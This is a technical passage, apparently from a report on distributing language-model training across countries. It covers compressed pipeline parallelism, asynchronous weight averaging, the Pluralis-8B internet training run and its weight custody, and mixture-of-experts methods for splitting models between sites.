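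X(l) = X(0) + Σ [A(i) · W₁(i) + M(i) · W₂(i)], summed over layers i = 1 to l.

X(l) has one row for each token and d columns. X(0) contains the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. A(i) and M(i) are the results of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer i, and W₁(i) and W₂(i) are the output projections.

When one matrix is multiplied by another, each row of the product is a weighted sum of the second matrix's rows. If the rows of all the output projections lie in one small subspace, everything the layers add to the residual stream lies there too. In the version that Avraham and colleagues used, each output projection has the form

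W = Z · Uᵀ.

All the layers share U, a d × k matrix with k much smaller than d. Its columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so Uᵀ · U is the identity matrix. Training adjusts only Z, which has k columns instead of the d columns in W.

The embeddings need separate treatment. Ramasinghe and colleagues first tried confining them to the same subspace, but the model got worse. They therefore gave each token an embedding with two parts: a full-width part that never changes, and a trainable part inside the subspace. Every site stores the table of fixed parts. If F is the fixed part for the tokens in a microbatch (plus any encoding of their positions), the exchange at a boundary is:

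- The sender computes C = (X − F) · U, which has k numbers per token, and sends it.
- The receiver computes X = C · Uᵀ + F.

The receiver recovers X exactly, apart from rounding error, because X − F lies in the subspace. The Agora run used k ≈ 51, a hundredth of the width, so the 671 megabits shrank to about 6.7 and the transfer time fell from 3.4 seconds to 0.03.

To look up F, every site must know which tokens are in the microbatch, so every site can read the training text. With this method, countries that contributed confidential data to a joint model couldn't hide it from their partners.

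### A worked example

Take a model with width d = 4 and a subspace with k = 2 directions:

u₁ = ½ · (1, 1, 1, 1)

u₂ = ½ · (1, 1, −1, −1)

Suppose a token has the fixed embedding (3, 0, 1, 2) and, for simplicity, a trainable embedding of zero. The first site holds two layers. Layer 1 adds 4u₁ + 2u₂, which is (3, 3, 1, 1), and layer 2 adds −2u₁ + 4u₂, which is (1, 1, −3, −3). The residual stream is now (7, 4, −1, 0).

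To send it, the site subtracts the fixed embedding, which leaves (4, 4, −2, −2). It multiplies this by each direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get 2 for u₁ and 6 for u₂. It sends only these two numbers. The second site computes 2u₁ + 6u₂ = (4, 4, −2, −2) and adds the fixed embedding to recover (7, 4, −1, 0).

In the backward pass, suppose the second site computes a gradient of (0.5, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4) for this token. It sends the two coordinates 0.4 and 0.2, and the first site reconstructs (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) from them. The mismatch with the original gradient doesn't affect training, because the first site's trainable weights can move the residual stream only along u₁ and u₂, and both gradients give the same slope in those directions. For example, increasing the u₁ coordinate by 0.1 changes the loss by about 0.04 whichever gradient the site uses.

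In this example, the model also loses some of what a layer could contribute. If the ideal contribution were (1, 0, 0, 0), the layer could get no closer than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

### What the constraint costs the model

In the Agora model, everything earlier layers have computed about a token, beyond its fixed embedding, must fit in about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. Attention and feed-forward calculations within a layer still use the full width. The constraint doesn't apply to the layers in the last stage, because they don't send activations to a later stage.

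The model also has fewer weights to train. The Agora model had about 8.6 billion, instead of the 12 billion in an unconstrained model of the same shape. A smaller test model had 0.94 billion instead of 1.4 billion. The 2025 version of the method kept the full matrices and forced them back into the subspace after every step. Storing only Z produces the same restriction with less memory, and Avraham and colleagues found that it also removed the gradient spikes that occurred early in training with the older version.

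Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the constraint does little harm because ordinary training already moves the output projections toward satisfying it. In an unconstrained 2-billion-parameter model, the matrices' stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix mainly uses, fell sharply during training. This argument is incomplete because each matrix might use few directions while different layers use different ones, and the method requires all of them to share the same few. A matrix with low stable rank can also have many weak directions that could still be useful. Only a comparison between constrained and unconstrained models can show whether the constraint does little harm.

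Ramasinghe and colleagues made several such comparisons. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, for which lower is better:

| Model and training | Test text | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | C4 | 12.53 | 12.61 |
| 640 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | BookCorpus | 12.67 | 12.79 |
| 2 billion parameters, 12 hours | OpenWebText | 46.75 | 47.22 |
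| 2 billion parameters, 12 hours | BookCorpus | 17.63 | 18.35 |
| 2 billion parameters, 12 hours | WikiText | 23.01 | 23.08 |

The constrained model did slightly better in every case. The 640-million-parameter result is more informative because that model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using a fixed amount of computation well. The larger model processed about 600 tokens per second, or only 26 million tokens in 12 hours, which is less than a thousandth of the amount recommended by that guideline. The test mainly shows that compression makes slow links usable. The constrained model trained over 80-megabit links at almost the speed of the unconstrained one over 100-gigabit links, while an unconstrained model on the slow links was 16 times slower.

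In the experiment closest to a split between countries, the same team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 modest data-centre GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. The model had 32 stages of one layer each, and every transfer between stages crossed from one region to another. Over links of 60 to 350 megabits per second, the compressed run kept pace with a run inside a single region, and its loss fell at the same rate. Without compression, the intercontinental run was 13 times slower. The experiment shows that training can continue with long-distance transfers in the middle of every step, whereas INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only every 38 minutes. However, one operator ran all the machines, and the slow GPUs left plenty of time to hide the delays.

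### Would the constraint hurt a larger model?

In earlier studies, compression errors built up from layer to layer and slowed training, which could be a reason to doubt that compressed pipelines will work for frontier models. Pluralis says its method introduces no such errors because the receiver reconstructs the activations exactly. Experiments by Ramasinghe and colleagues support this claim. Hidden errors should have hurt deeper models more, but the gap did not grow between 8 layers and 16.

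Exact reconstruction doesn't remove the constraint. The 51 shared directions may be enough for a small model but not for a frontier model, which trains on far more text and must learn rarer skills. The more recent experiments provide little evidence on this. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of about 1 billion parameters and width 2,048 with k = 40, for roughly 10,000 steps or 42 billion tokens. The loss curves of the old and new versions of the method coincided with each other and with a centralized reference run. But Avraham and colleagues don't specify whether the reference had the constraint, so the test may only show that the two versions are equivalent. In the public 8.6-billion-parameter run, the centralized reference did have the same constraint, so comparing the losses can show the effect of training over the internet but not the effect of the subspace.

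The longest clear comparison with an unconstrained model is therefore at 640 million parameters, and all the comparisons come from Pluralis itself. Avraham and colleagues observe that k rose only from 40 to 51 as the width grew from 2,048 to 5,120, which suggests that wider models may tolerate stronger compression, but they rightly don't claim a scaling law from two data points.

Governments could avoid much of this uncertainty by compressing less. A 2-gigabit-per-second link could carry about 510 coordinates per token in the time a 200-megabit link carries a tenth as many. That is a tenth of the Agora model's width rather than a hundredth. The evidence makes hundredfold compression plausible for models of a few billion parameters, but a builder of a much larger model would have good reason to pay for faster links and use a larger subspace.

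### Keeping copies of a stage together

A single machine is usually too slow to handle a whole stage, so several workers hold copies of the stage and process different microbatches. Each worker updates its own copy, and the copies diverge unless the workers average them. One transformer layer in a model of width 5,120 contains about 315 million weights, or 10 gigabits in 32-bit numbers, which would take 50 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

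Agora uses a method called AsyncSPARTA, which averages a small part of the weights at a time while training continues:

1. Every 20 steps, all the workers in a stage take a snapshot of the same 5 percent of their weights.
2. They average these snapshots in the background and keep training.
3. When the average arrives, each worker updates those weights by the rule w ← w + (average − snapshot).

Suppose a weight was 1.00 in one worker's snapshot, the average is 0.94, and the worker has meanwhile trained the weight to 1.03. Replacing it with 0.94 would erase that progress. The rule instead gives 1.03 + (0.94 − 1.00) = 0.97. Successive rounds cover different weights, so the workers average each weight once every 400 steps. One round for a single layer involves about 0.5 gigabits and takes 2.5 seconds at 200 megabits per second.

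Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncMesh*, tested a slightly more elaborate version of the correction, which estimates each weight's recent movement from a running average. In a data centre, they trained a 163-million-parameter model with four stages and two copies of each, and delayed every average by ten steps. The correction lowered perplexity on WikiText from 24.8 to 21.1, about the same as the 21.2 of fully synchronized training. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 19.53, against 19.62 for the synchronized version. The method tolerated a delay of 50 steps, but training failed when the delay was 100 steps or when the workers averaged 40 percent or more of the weights at once.

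Drifting copies also limit how trainers can route the work. If one worker handles the forward pass of a microbatch and another handles the backward pass, the second computes gradients for activations that its weights didn't produce. In the 1-billion-parameter Agora tests, routing the two passes randomly left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which means about 50 percent higher perplexity. Agora therefore sends the backward pass of each microbatch to the same workers that ran its forward pass.

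If a few national data centres split the model, all copies of a stage could be in the same building, where fast links make ordinary averaging easy. AsyncSPARTA would be useful if two sites held the same layers to guard against failures, although more combinations of hosts could then assemble the complete model.

### Idle time and stale gradients

Even with fast links, some stages of a pipeline are idle at the start and end of each batch. With four stages and four microbatches, the forward passes take seven time slots, and each stage works in only four of them. With 16 microbatches, each stage works in 16 of 19. The stages normally wait for all the backward passes to finish before updating their weights and starting the next batch.

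In an asynchronous pipeline, each stage updates its weights as soon as it has a gradient and continues with the next microbatch. No stage waits, but the gradients are stale, because the weights have changed since the forward pass that produced them. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, give the delay at stage i of P, counted in updates, as

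τ(i) = (2(P − i) + 1) / 2K, rounded down,

where K is the number of microbatches between updates. With eight stages and an update after every microbatch, the first stage changes its weights seven times before a gradient returns. The last stage has no delay.

Their remedy adapts the Nesterov momentum that DiLoCo uses in its outer optimizer:

d(t) = γ · (w(t) − w(t−1))

w(t+1) = w(t) + d(t) − η · (1 − γ) · g(t−τ).

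Here g(t−τ) is the stale gradient, η is the learning rate and γ is close to 1 (0.99 in the experiments). Because γ is close to 1, each update mostly continues the previous one and the weights follow a smooth path. The stage computes its gradient slightly further along that path, nearer to where the weights will be when the gradient arrives. An eight-stage model with 134 million parameters reached a perplexity of 27.7 on WikiText, compared with 30.6 for a synchronous pipeline and 99.5 for an asynchronous one without correction. A 1-billion-parameter model also did better than its synchronous counterpart. Results became slightly worse as the number of stages grew.

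Researchers outside Pluralis found a larger penalty for long pipelines. Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, divided a 95-million-parameter model into 32 stages. The best of the existing methods they tested, which included the Nesterov one, needed 4.2 times as many steps as training without a pipeline to reach the same loss. They trace the problem to Adam's separate step size for each weight. The directions in which the loss changes most steeply usually involve many weights at once, so Adam's updates swing back and forth across them, and an old gradient may point the wrong way. They rotate the coordinates so that the steep directions line up with the axes before Adam sets its step sizes. With 32 stages, this reduced the number of steps from 4.2 times that of training without a pipeline to 1.27 times. At 3 billion parameters,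 the rotated method needed 82 percent fewer steps than the best alternative.

Old gradients would be less of a problem for a run split across a handful of countries. With four stages and an update after every microbatch, the longest delay is three updates. If each stage waits for 16 microbatches before it updates, the formula gives no delay. But the formula assumes that transfers take about as long as computation. On a slow or very long link, more microbatches would be in transit at once and the gradients would be older.

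The Agora run used the ordinary AdamW optimizer without either correction. Its stages updated their weights only after processing 2,048 sequences, and hundreds of trainers, each with one sequence in progress, kept the workers supplied. Pluralis also had to change gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Developers usually apply the limit to the whole model's gradient, which would have forced all seven stages to exchange totals and wait for one another at every step. Each stage in Agora instead applied its own limit, which was 1/√7 (about 0.38) for most stages and twice that for the last, where gradients were larger.

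## The Pluralis-8B run: what was shown and who held which weights

Pluralis combined these methods in a public run from 14 May to 23 June 2026, which trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. People outside the company connected 330 machines. Avraham and colleagues put the training compute at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half that of INTELLECT-1. Measured by compute, the Pluralis-8B run is the largest documented run over the internet with a model split by layers. Pluralis trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, in September 2026, but on only 62 billion tokens, according to its *What is Agora?*.

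Node0, a forerunner of Pluralis-8B, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in 2025. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, it ran for just over three weeks and had 303 active participants. Workers with the same stage had to average their gradients at every step, and these exchanges often failed. Some workers averaged with only a tenth of their peers. For Pluralis-8B, the company switched to averaging a few of the weights at a time in the background.

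### Workers, trainers and the authorizer

Pluralis divided the model into seven stages. Pluralis' *Memory & Communication* gives the size of each:

| Stage | Contents | Trainable parameters | Pluralis nodes | Contributor nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 layers and the token embeddings | 1.37 billion | 8 | none |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 layers | 0.91 billion | 4 | up to about 12 |
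| Last | 6 layers and the output matrix | 2.73 billion | 16 | none |

Each node was a worker with one GPU, and about 745 trainers, which needed no GPU, kept the workers supplied. Pluralis also ran an authorizer, a service that decided who could join. It admitted a machine in four steps:

1. It checked that the machine had at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 200 megabits per second of download bandwidth, and a round-trip time of at most 80 milliseconds. It also checked that the contributor had not altered the software.
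2. It assigned the machine to whichever middle stage was shortest of capacity.
3. It gave the machine a link to a recent checkpoint of that stage only, as Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* explains.
4. It issued a signed credential that other machines could verify for themselves. The credential soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew it.

The downloaded checkpoint was usually out of date, so a new worker spent 400 steps only receiving averaged weights and another 100 processing text without influencing the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours. The authorizer let in at most 60 contributor nodes at a time, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run.

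The 80-millisecond limit kept out most distant machines. Light in fibre could travel 8,000 kilometres and back in that time, but real routes are longer and add delays. Pluralis' *Quick Start* applies the same limit and advises contributors to rent machines in North America because the company routinely rejects those elsewhere. The median contributor to Pluralis-8B had a round-trip time of only 28 milliseconds. Pluralis-8B split the model but mostly avoided intercontinental delays, whereas INTELLECT-1 had nodes on three continents but gave each a full copy of the model.

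### Speed and efficiency

The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. In the middle stages, the median communication time per microbatch was 139 milliseconds and the median computation time was 276 milliseconds. A worker can receive one microbatch while it computes another, so a typical contributor could hide most of the communication delay. Contributors with fast GPUs and slow connections could not, because their communication took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as their computation.

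GPUs in the middle stages were busy 42 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent in the first stage and 81 percent in the last. Slow connections explain only part of the difference. Pluralis also kept more workers in the middle stages than it needed, so that the run would not slow down when some left, and the last stage limited the run's speed because it had the most computation.

To measure efficiency, Avraham and colleagues divide tokens per second by the combined rated speed of all the GPUs, in trillions of operations per second. Pluralis-8B achieved 4.2. On the run's public dashboard, Pluralis gives 6.74 for eight H100s in one place training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The internet run was therefore about 63 percent as efficient. The network probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because Agora's workers discard their intermediate results after the forward pass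 and repeat that pass before the backward pass, which adds roughly a third to the computation.

The run was also small by data-centre standards. Its GPUs had a combined rated speed equal to that of about 40 H100s, and about 25 H100s in one building would have trained just as fast at the baseline's efficiency.

### The loss comparison

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared its loss curve with that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster, where all the machines were identical and every exchange succeeded. The reference run's loss was slightly lower, but the two curves stayed close.

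Both runs used the same compressed model and sparse averaging, so the small gap between them reflects only the effects of decentralized execution (uneven machines, failed exchanges, and workers joining and leaving), not those of compression or sparse averaging. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, so the gap was not measured directly for the rest of the public run, which continued to 60,000.

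Pluralis had planned the learning-rate schedule for 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset, but the rate was still at about 63 percent of its peak when the run ended. Loss usually falls further as the learning rate approaches zero, so the model could probably have reached a loss below 2.41. Avraham and colleagues judge the run by training loss rather than benchmark scores, so the model can't be compared with others in the way INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B could.

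The run provided good evidence that a split model can survive the departure of many machines. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same time. Training loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. No layers disappeared, because Pluralis itself held four copies of every middle stage.

### What the contributors held

Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors, whose nodes each held one middle stage, about a tenth of the model. That satisfies condition (a), that no site stores all the weights at one time. Pluralis never put the first and last stages on a contributor's machine. Those stages contain 4.1 billion of the 8.6 billion parameters, so the contributors would have lacked nearly half the model even if they had all pooled their stages.

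Condition (b), that no site sees all the weights over the course of the run, also held for contributors, but only because Pluralis kept the two end stages. A contributor could leave, rejoin and receive a different middle stage. The authorizer admitted 208 clients and later readmitted 106 of them. Contributors could also run several machines at once, and 176 people or organisations supplied the 330 nodes. Avraham and colleagues describe assigning stages by capacity and mention no rule that tied a contributor to one stage. Someone who ran five machines, or rejoined enough times, might have collected all five middle stages.

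### What Pluralis held

Pluralis had the complete model throughout. It was the only participant for the first 5,000 steps, with eight nodes in every stage, and it still had at least four in each stage afterwards. If its nodes count as one site, the run failed condition (a) from the first step. Pluralis ran the end stages on rented cloud machines, so a cloud company that hosted nodes from all seven stages would also have had physical access to the whole model.

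The run also failed condition (c), that no operator or store holds every part, in two further ways:

- **Averaging.** Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis nodes, which calculated the averages and returned them. These nodes therefore received every weight in the middle stages once every 400 steps. They would have acquired those stages even if they had not been training copies themselves.
- **Checkpoints.** Every 500 steps, Pluralis nodes saved their stages to cloud storage. Anyone who controlled that storage could have put the seven parts together.

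Pluralis coordinated the run and also supplied much of its computing power. Early on, the dashboard showed the company's machines supplying 92 percent. The contributors' share grew later, but Pluralis still supplied a little over half if all its nodes had the same type of GPU.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". In *Training Architecture*, Pluralis makes the narrower claim that no one contributor holds the complete weights, which is accurate for Pluralis-8B. In an equivalent arrangement for an alliance, a central agency would hold the complete weights and no member government would. Some alliances might want that, but it would not give their members joint custody.

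### Whether Pluralis scrambled the weights

Avraham and colleagues also mention Unextractable Protocol Models, the method for making parts from different moments incompatible, as an extension of Agora. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its results by a matrix A, and the next begins by multiplying them by B. From time to time, the two stages agree on a random invertible matrix T and make the replacements

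A ← A · T

B ← T⁻¹ · B.

The product A · B stays the same, so the model works as before. But a contributor who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would have A and T⁻¹ · B, which do not work together.

Two facts indicate that Pluralis did not use this method in the public run. The method requires neighbouring stages to send each other the matrix T, but Pluralis lists five kinds of network traffic in Agora and none includes such a matrix. Avraham and colleagues also compared weights saved 500 steps apart. The difference was about as small as that between copies of the same stage at a single moment, whereas random transformations would have made the saved weights look unrelated.

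The choice of optimizer also suggests that the run did not use scrambling. Long and colleagues trained with Muon, whose updates remain equivalent when T is a rotation. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which has a separate step size for each weight and so would behave differently after each rotation. Long and colleagues tested training on models the size of GPT-2 and ran all their experiments as simulations on single machines. Scrambling would have made it harder for a contributor to collect stages over time, but it would not have kept the model from Pluralis, which held matching copies of every stage at the same time.

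### Removing the central holder

Without an operator like Pluralis, members would have to host the first and last stages themselves. Pluralis kept these stages on its own machines because it wanted reliable computers with fast connections, which any national data centre could provide. The last stage is three times the size of a middle one, but the organisers could give it fewer layers or assign it to the member with the most GPUs.

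In Agora's joining procedure, the first worker in a new stage keeps its own random starting weights. Each government could therefore initialise its stage privately, and nobody would need to distribute a complete model at the start.

Each site would also have to do its own averaging and store its own checkpoints. Averaging combines only copies of the same stage, so it could stay inside one data centre. Snewin explains that the stages in Node0 advanced separately and had no common step count, so the software saved each stage separately and matched the saved parts by time. Governments could do the same with separate stores, and after a failure they would only need to agree on a time to return to.

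The authorizer could remain central, since it does not need the weights, but its rule for assigning stages would have to change so that each government stayed permanently on one stage, even when another was short of machines. In its September 2026 run, Pluralis removed the trainers and had workers send activations directly to the next stage. It also moved the addresses and progress records, which the machines in Pluralis-8B had stored among themselves, to a central service that holds no weights. If an alliance used such a service, members would have to trust its operator not to halt the run or misdirect traffic.

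In Pluralis-8B, a middle stage had about 16 copies, so averaging diluted the effect of any one faulty worker. If each stage were given to a single government, that government would control every copy of its stage and could sabotage the model without having its errors averaged away. Pluralis' *Overview* describes defences against participants who try to disrupt training as future work.

These changes were not tested together in the Pluralis-8B run. They mostly concern who runs existing parts of the system, and none requires a new way to train, so there is little reason to expect them to affect what the model learns. The harder problem is keeping the run going when a member withdraws, because the copies that protected Pluralis-8B against departures also gave Pluralis the complete model.

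### From single GPUs to national sites

Much of Agora's complexity comes from handling unreliable participants, and a run across a few national data centres would avoid most of it. Only Pluralis nodes ran the first stage of Pluralis-8B, so that stage gives some idea of how steady participants would perform. Almost every averaging exchange in it succeeded, its copies stayed closer together than those of the middle stages, and its median communication time was 19 milliseconds. However, these nodes had data-centre connections, so the results are better evidence about the effect of reliability than about the effect of distance.

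Faster links alone might help less than expected. Among contributors who met the 200-megabit minimum, extra bandwidth did not increase how much work a machine completed. Latency seemed to matter more. Contributors with the shortest round trips completed an average of 98 microbatches per minute, and those with the longest completed 58. Some of this difference came from the GPUs, which tended to be more productive on the nearest machines. Agora's routing also added to the delay from distance, because every microbatch returned to its trainer between stages. Direct connections between sites would remove that detour.

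The largest difference is in computing power. At 170,000 tokens per second, with about 51 numbers of 32 bits per token, all the activations crossing one boundary came to

170,000 × 51 × 32 bits ≈ 280 megabits per second,

with the same amount of gradients returning. An ordinary 1-gigabit connection could have carried the traffic for the whole run. Without compression, it would have needed 28 gigabits per second in each direction.

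An alliance with 40,000 H100s would have about a thousand times the computing power of the Pluralis-8B run. If it trained the same model at the same efficiency, it would need about 280 gigabits per second at each boundary, even with compression. It would more likely train a much larger model, which needs less bandwidth per unit of computation, as Avraham and colleagues argue. Each site would also need to spread its stage over thousands of GPUs, while an Agora worker uses one. Data centres already have methods for that, but the Pluralis-8B run did not test them together with a compressed split between sites.

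## Splitting a mixture-of-experts model by experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the weights. Sites could therefore each hold some of the experts and either send tokens to one another or train mostly separately. Sending tokens keeps the usual training method but needs very fast links between sites. Training separately needs little communication, but the experts may not work well together.

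### Routers and experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, several smaller experts replace the single feed-forward block of an ordinary transformer layer. The router that chooses among them is a small matrix W with one row per expert. It multiplies W by the token's activations x to give each expert a score, and picks the k experts with the highest scores. The output is

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

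Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The weights pᵢ usually come from the softmax function, which turns the chosen experts' scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If four experts score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 and k is 2, the router picks experts 1 and 3, and the output is 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₃(x). The model does not run the other two experts for this token.

Developers can add experts without adding much computation per token, so experts hold most of a modern model's parameters. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). Since each token uses one thirty-second of the expert weights, these figures imply that about 98 percent of the parameters are in experts.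 DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), so at least about 95 percent must be in experts that the router can skip. DeepSeek's models also have shared experts that process every token, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. Every site would need a copy of these shared experts and of the attention layers.

### Sending tokens to remote experts

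In expert parallelism across sites, each site processes its own share of the text, and only the experts are in different places. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) divides the work of each layer into three steps:

1. **Dispatch.** Each site sends every token's activations to the sites that hold its chosen experts.
2. **Computation.** Each site runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
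3. **Combine.** The results return to the site that the token came from, which adds them up.

Dispatch and combine are all-to-all exchanges, in which any site may have data to send to any other, in amounts that depend on the text. The backward pass repeats both exchanges in reverse. No site can start the next layer until its results are back, so the busiest link or site limits the training speed, as *Accelerating MoE Training through Expert Placement and Replica Coordination* (2026) points out.

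Suppose four sites each hold a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's experts and the router uses all experts equally. In a given layer, all four of a token's experts are at its own site only about once in 300 times. On average, the token is sent to two other sites in each of the 36 layers. Even if a site sends only one copy of a token to each destination and gets one combined result back, the links carry about 50 times as much data as they would in a four-stage pipeline. If the sites are 5,000 kilometres apart, the 36 round trips in the forward pass and 36 in the backward pass take at least 3.6 seconds per microbatch, compared with 0.15 seconds for the pipeline.

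Developers could train the router to choose experts at only one or two sites for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model limited how many nodes each token could be sent to, but DeepSeek removed the limit in V4. Limiting the number of sites would reduce the data sent between them, but each token would still require a round trip in almost every layer.

Expert parallelism is difficult even inside one data centre. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) states that communication between devices dominated training time in a single cluster. In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed using expert parallelism over the internet. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, they calculated that a hundred thousand desktop computers had far more raw computing power than the cluster that trained GPT-3. Their system, Learning@home, put experts on volunteers' computers,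 sent each input to a few experts, and continued without any that failed to respond. Ryabinin later worked on SWARM, which splits the model by layers instead.

*HybridEP* is a more recent attempt to make expert parallelism work between data centres. It reports that expert parallelism can take up more than 90 percent of training time at low bandwidth. To reduce this, it sends the experts to the tokens when that means transferring less data. This can be the case because tokens have to travel both ways and their traffic grows with the amount of text, while an expert travels one way and stays the same size however many tokens use it.

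In the largest test, four machines joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet, with eight GPUs each, stood in for data centres. When token traffic was highest, a training step took 5.2 seconds, compared with 28.5 seconds for an ordinary expert-parallel system. The test covered low bandwidth but not long distances.

HybridEP does not help keep the weights from sites, because sites send one another their experts. At its fastest settings, every site collects all the experts at every step. HybridEP compresses the experts fiftyfold by sending only their largest differences from an average expert, but training with these compressed copies gave almost the same loss as ordinary training, so a site that saved them would probably have a good approximation of the model.

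### FoMoE: training with only some of the experts

If no tokens cross between sites, each site has to train with the experts it has. *DiPaCo* (Douillard et al., 2024) describes a related approach, a model built from modules that combine into 256 paths of 150 million parameters each. Each worker trained one path on documents selected for it in advance, and periodically averaged its modules with those of workers whose paths shared them. Choosing one path for each input gave better results than an ordinary model with a billion parameters. No worker needed all the modules, but each had a complete, working small model.

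Sani, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FoMoE*, apply the idea to mixture-of-experts models. Every site holds the attention layers, embeddings and any shared experts, plus some of the other experts. With M sites, N experts per layer and each expert present at O sites, a site holds

n = (O / M) · N

experts per layer. When O = 1, every expert is at one site only. When O = M, every site has a full replica. A training round has four steps:

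1. A central coordinator assigns experts to sites and distributes the weights.
2. Each site trains its partial model for K steps on its own text.
3. All sites average the shared layers in an all-reduce. Sites that hold the same expert average that expert among themselves.
4. An outer optimizer updates the averaged weights, as in DiLoCo.

Sani and colleagues test two ways to handle a token whose best expert is at another site. In most experiments, each site keeps only its own experts' rows of the router, so every token goes to a local expert. The alternative is to keep the whole router and let it select absent "ghost experts". The site then skips that expert's calculation, and the token continues with the output of the attention layers and any local experts. FoMoE's router scores each expert separately with a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so a missing expert does not change the weights of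 those that remain.

#### Savings in memory and traffic

In each round, a site sends

2(M − 1)/M · S + 2(O − 1)/O · X,

where S is the size of the shared layers and X is the size of the experts the site holds. With O = 1, the second term is zero and no expert crosses the network.

Sani and colleagues describe a 104-billion-parameter design with about 69 billion parameters in experts. With four sites and O = 1, each site would hold about 52 billion parameters. At their estimate of 18 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, each site would need 0.9 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.9 for a full replica, and would send about a third as much data per round. They calculated this model's performance from formulas and did not train it. The overall saving they report over other methods that average rarely is smaller, at up to 1.42 times less traffic. Compared with ordinary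 data parallelism, they report up to 45 times less traffic. Skipping tokens made a 150-million-parameter model run up to 1.4 times faster.

#### Loss compared with full replicas

Sani and colleagues measured quality only on a model with 54 million parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens. The table shows its perplexity (lower is better) when sites averaged every 32 steps and kept the same experts throughout. The last figure in each row is for full replicas.

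| Number of sites | Each expert at one site | At two sites | At four sites | At eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111.5 | 105.0 | | |
| 4 | 121.4 | 112.0 | 103.9 | |
| 8 | 135.7 | 122.5 | 114.7 | 106.9 |

With four sites, keeping each expert at only one site raised perplexity by 17 percent, or by 25 percent when the sites averaged every 64 steps. These runs used a version of the method that also averages the optimizer state. That version gave better results than DiLoCo but sends about three times as much data.

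Sani and colleagues conclude that placing each expert at about four sites gives the best balance of quality and cost. In an alliance of four countries, each country would then hold a full copy of the model, while in an alliance of eight, each would hold half the experts.

The test model is also a poor guide to large ones. Its vocabulary has 200,000 entries, so about 51 million of its 54 million parameters are token embeddings. The experts have only about 2 million, or 4 percent, although they are two-thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. A site with a quarter of the experts therefore still had 97 percent of the parameters. The test doesn't show how much quality a model would lose if experts that never trained together made up 90 percent or more of its weights.

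### Frozen copies of the other experts

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids skipping tokens by giving each node a full copy of the model. Each node trains only the shared layers and its own experts. When the router chooses another node's expert, the token passes through a frozen copy of that expert. The system replaces the frozen copies with updated ones after each round.

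Their largest model trained from scratch had 7.3 billion parameters, divided among four nodes that each trained eight of the 32 experts in every layer. Each node updated about 2.5 billion parameters and uploaded 9.8 gigabytes per round, instead of the 28.6 gigabytes needed for the whole model. In a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, the method averaged 51.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for DiLoCo and 50.0 for centralized training.

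These results are much more encouraging than FoMoE's, but every node still has all the weights, because it keeps frozen copies of the rest of the model. The frozen copies may also explain part of the difference in quality, because they let each expert learn alongside recent versions of all the others. Zhang and colleagues also found that experts trained on too little text when each node updated only its own experts. Early in training, they therefore moved each expert slightly toward the most similar experts from all nodes. Without this step, the benchmark average fell from 51.0 to 49.0. An alliance could not easily use this step, because somebody has to compare all the experts and mix their weights.

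### Experts trained without any exchange

Parties can also train experts entirely on their own and combine them at the end. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed such a method for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. It works as follows:

1. One party trains an ordinary model on public data and gives everyone a copy.
2. Each data owner builds a version with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward block. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on its own data.
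3. The owner also trains one row of the router, which learns when to prefer the new expert to the public one.
4. Someone collects the new experts and router rows and assembles them into a single model.

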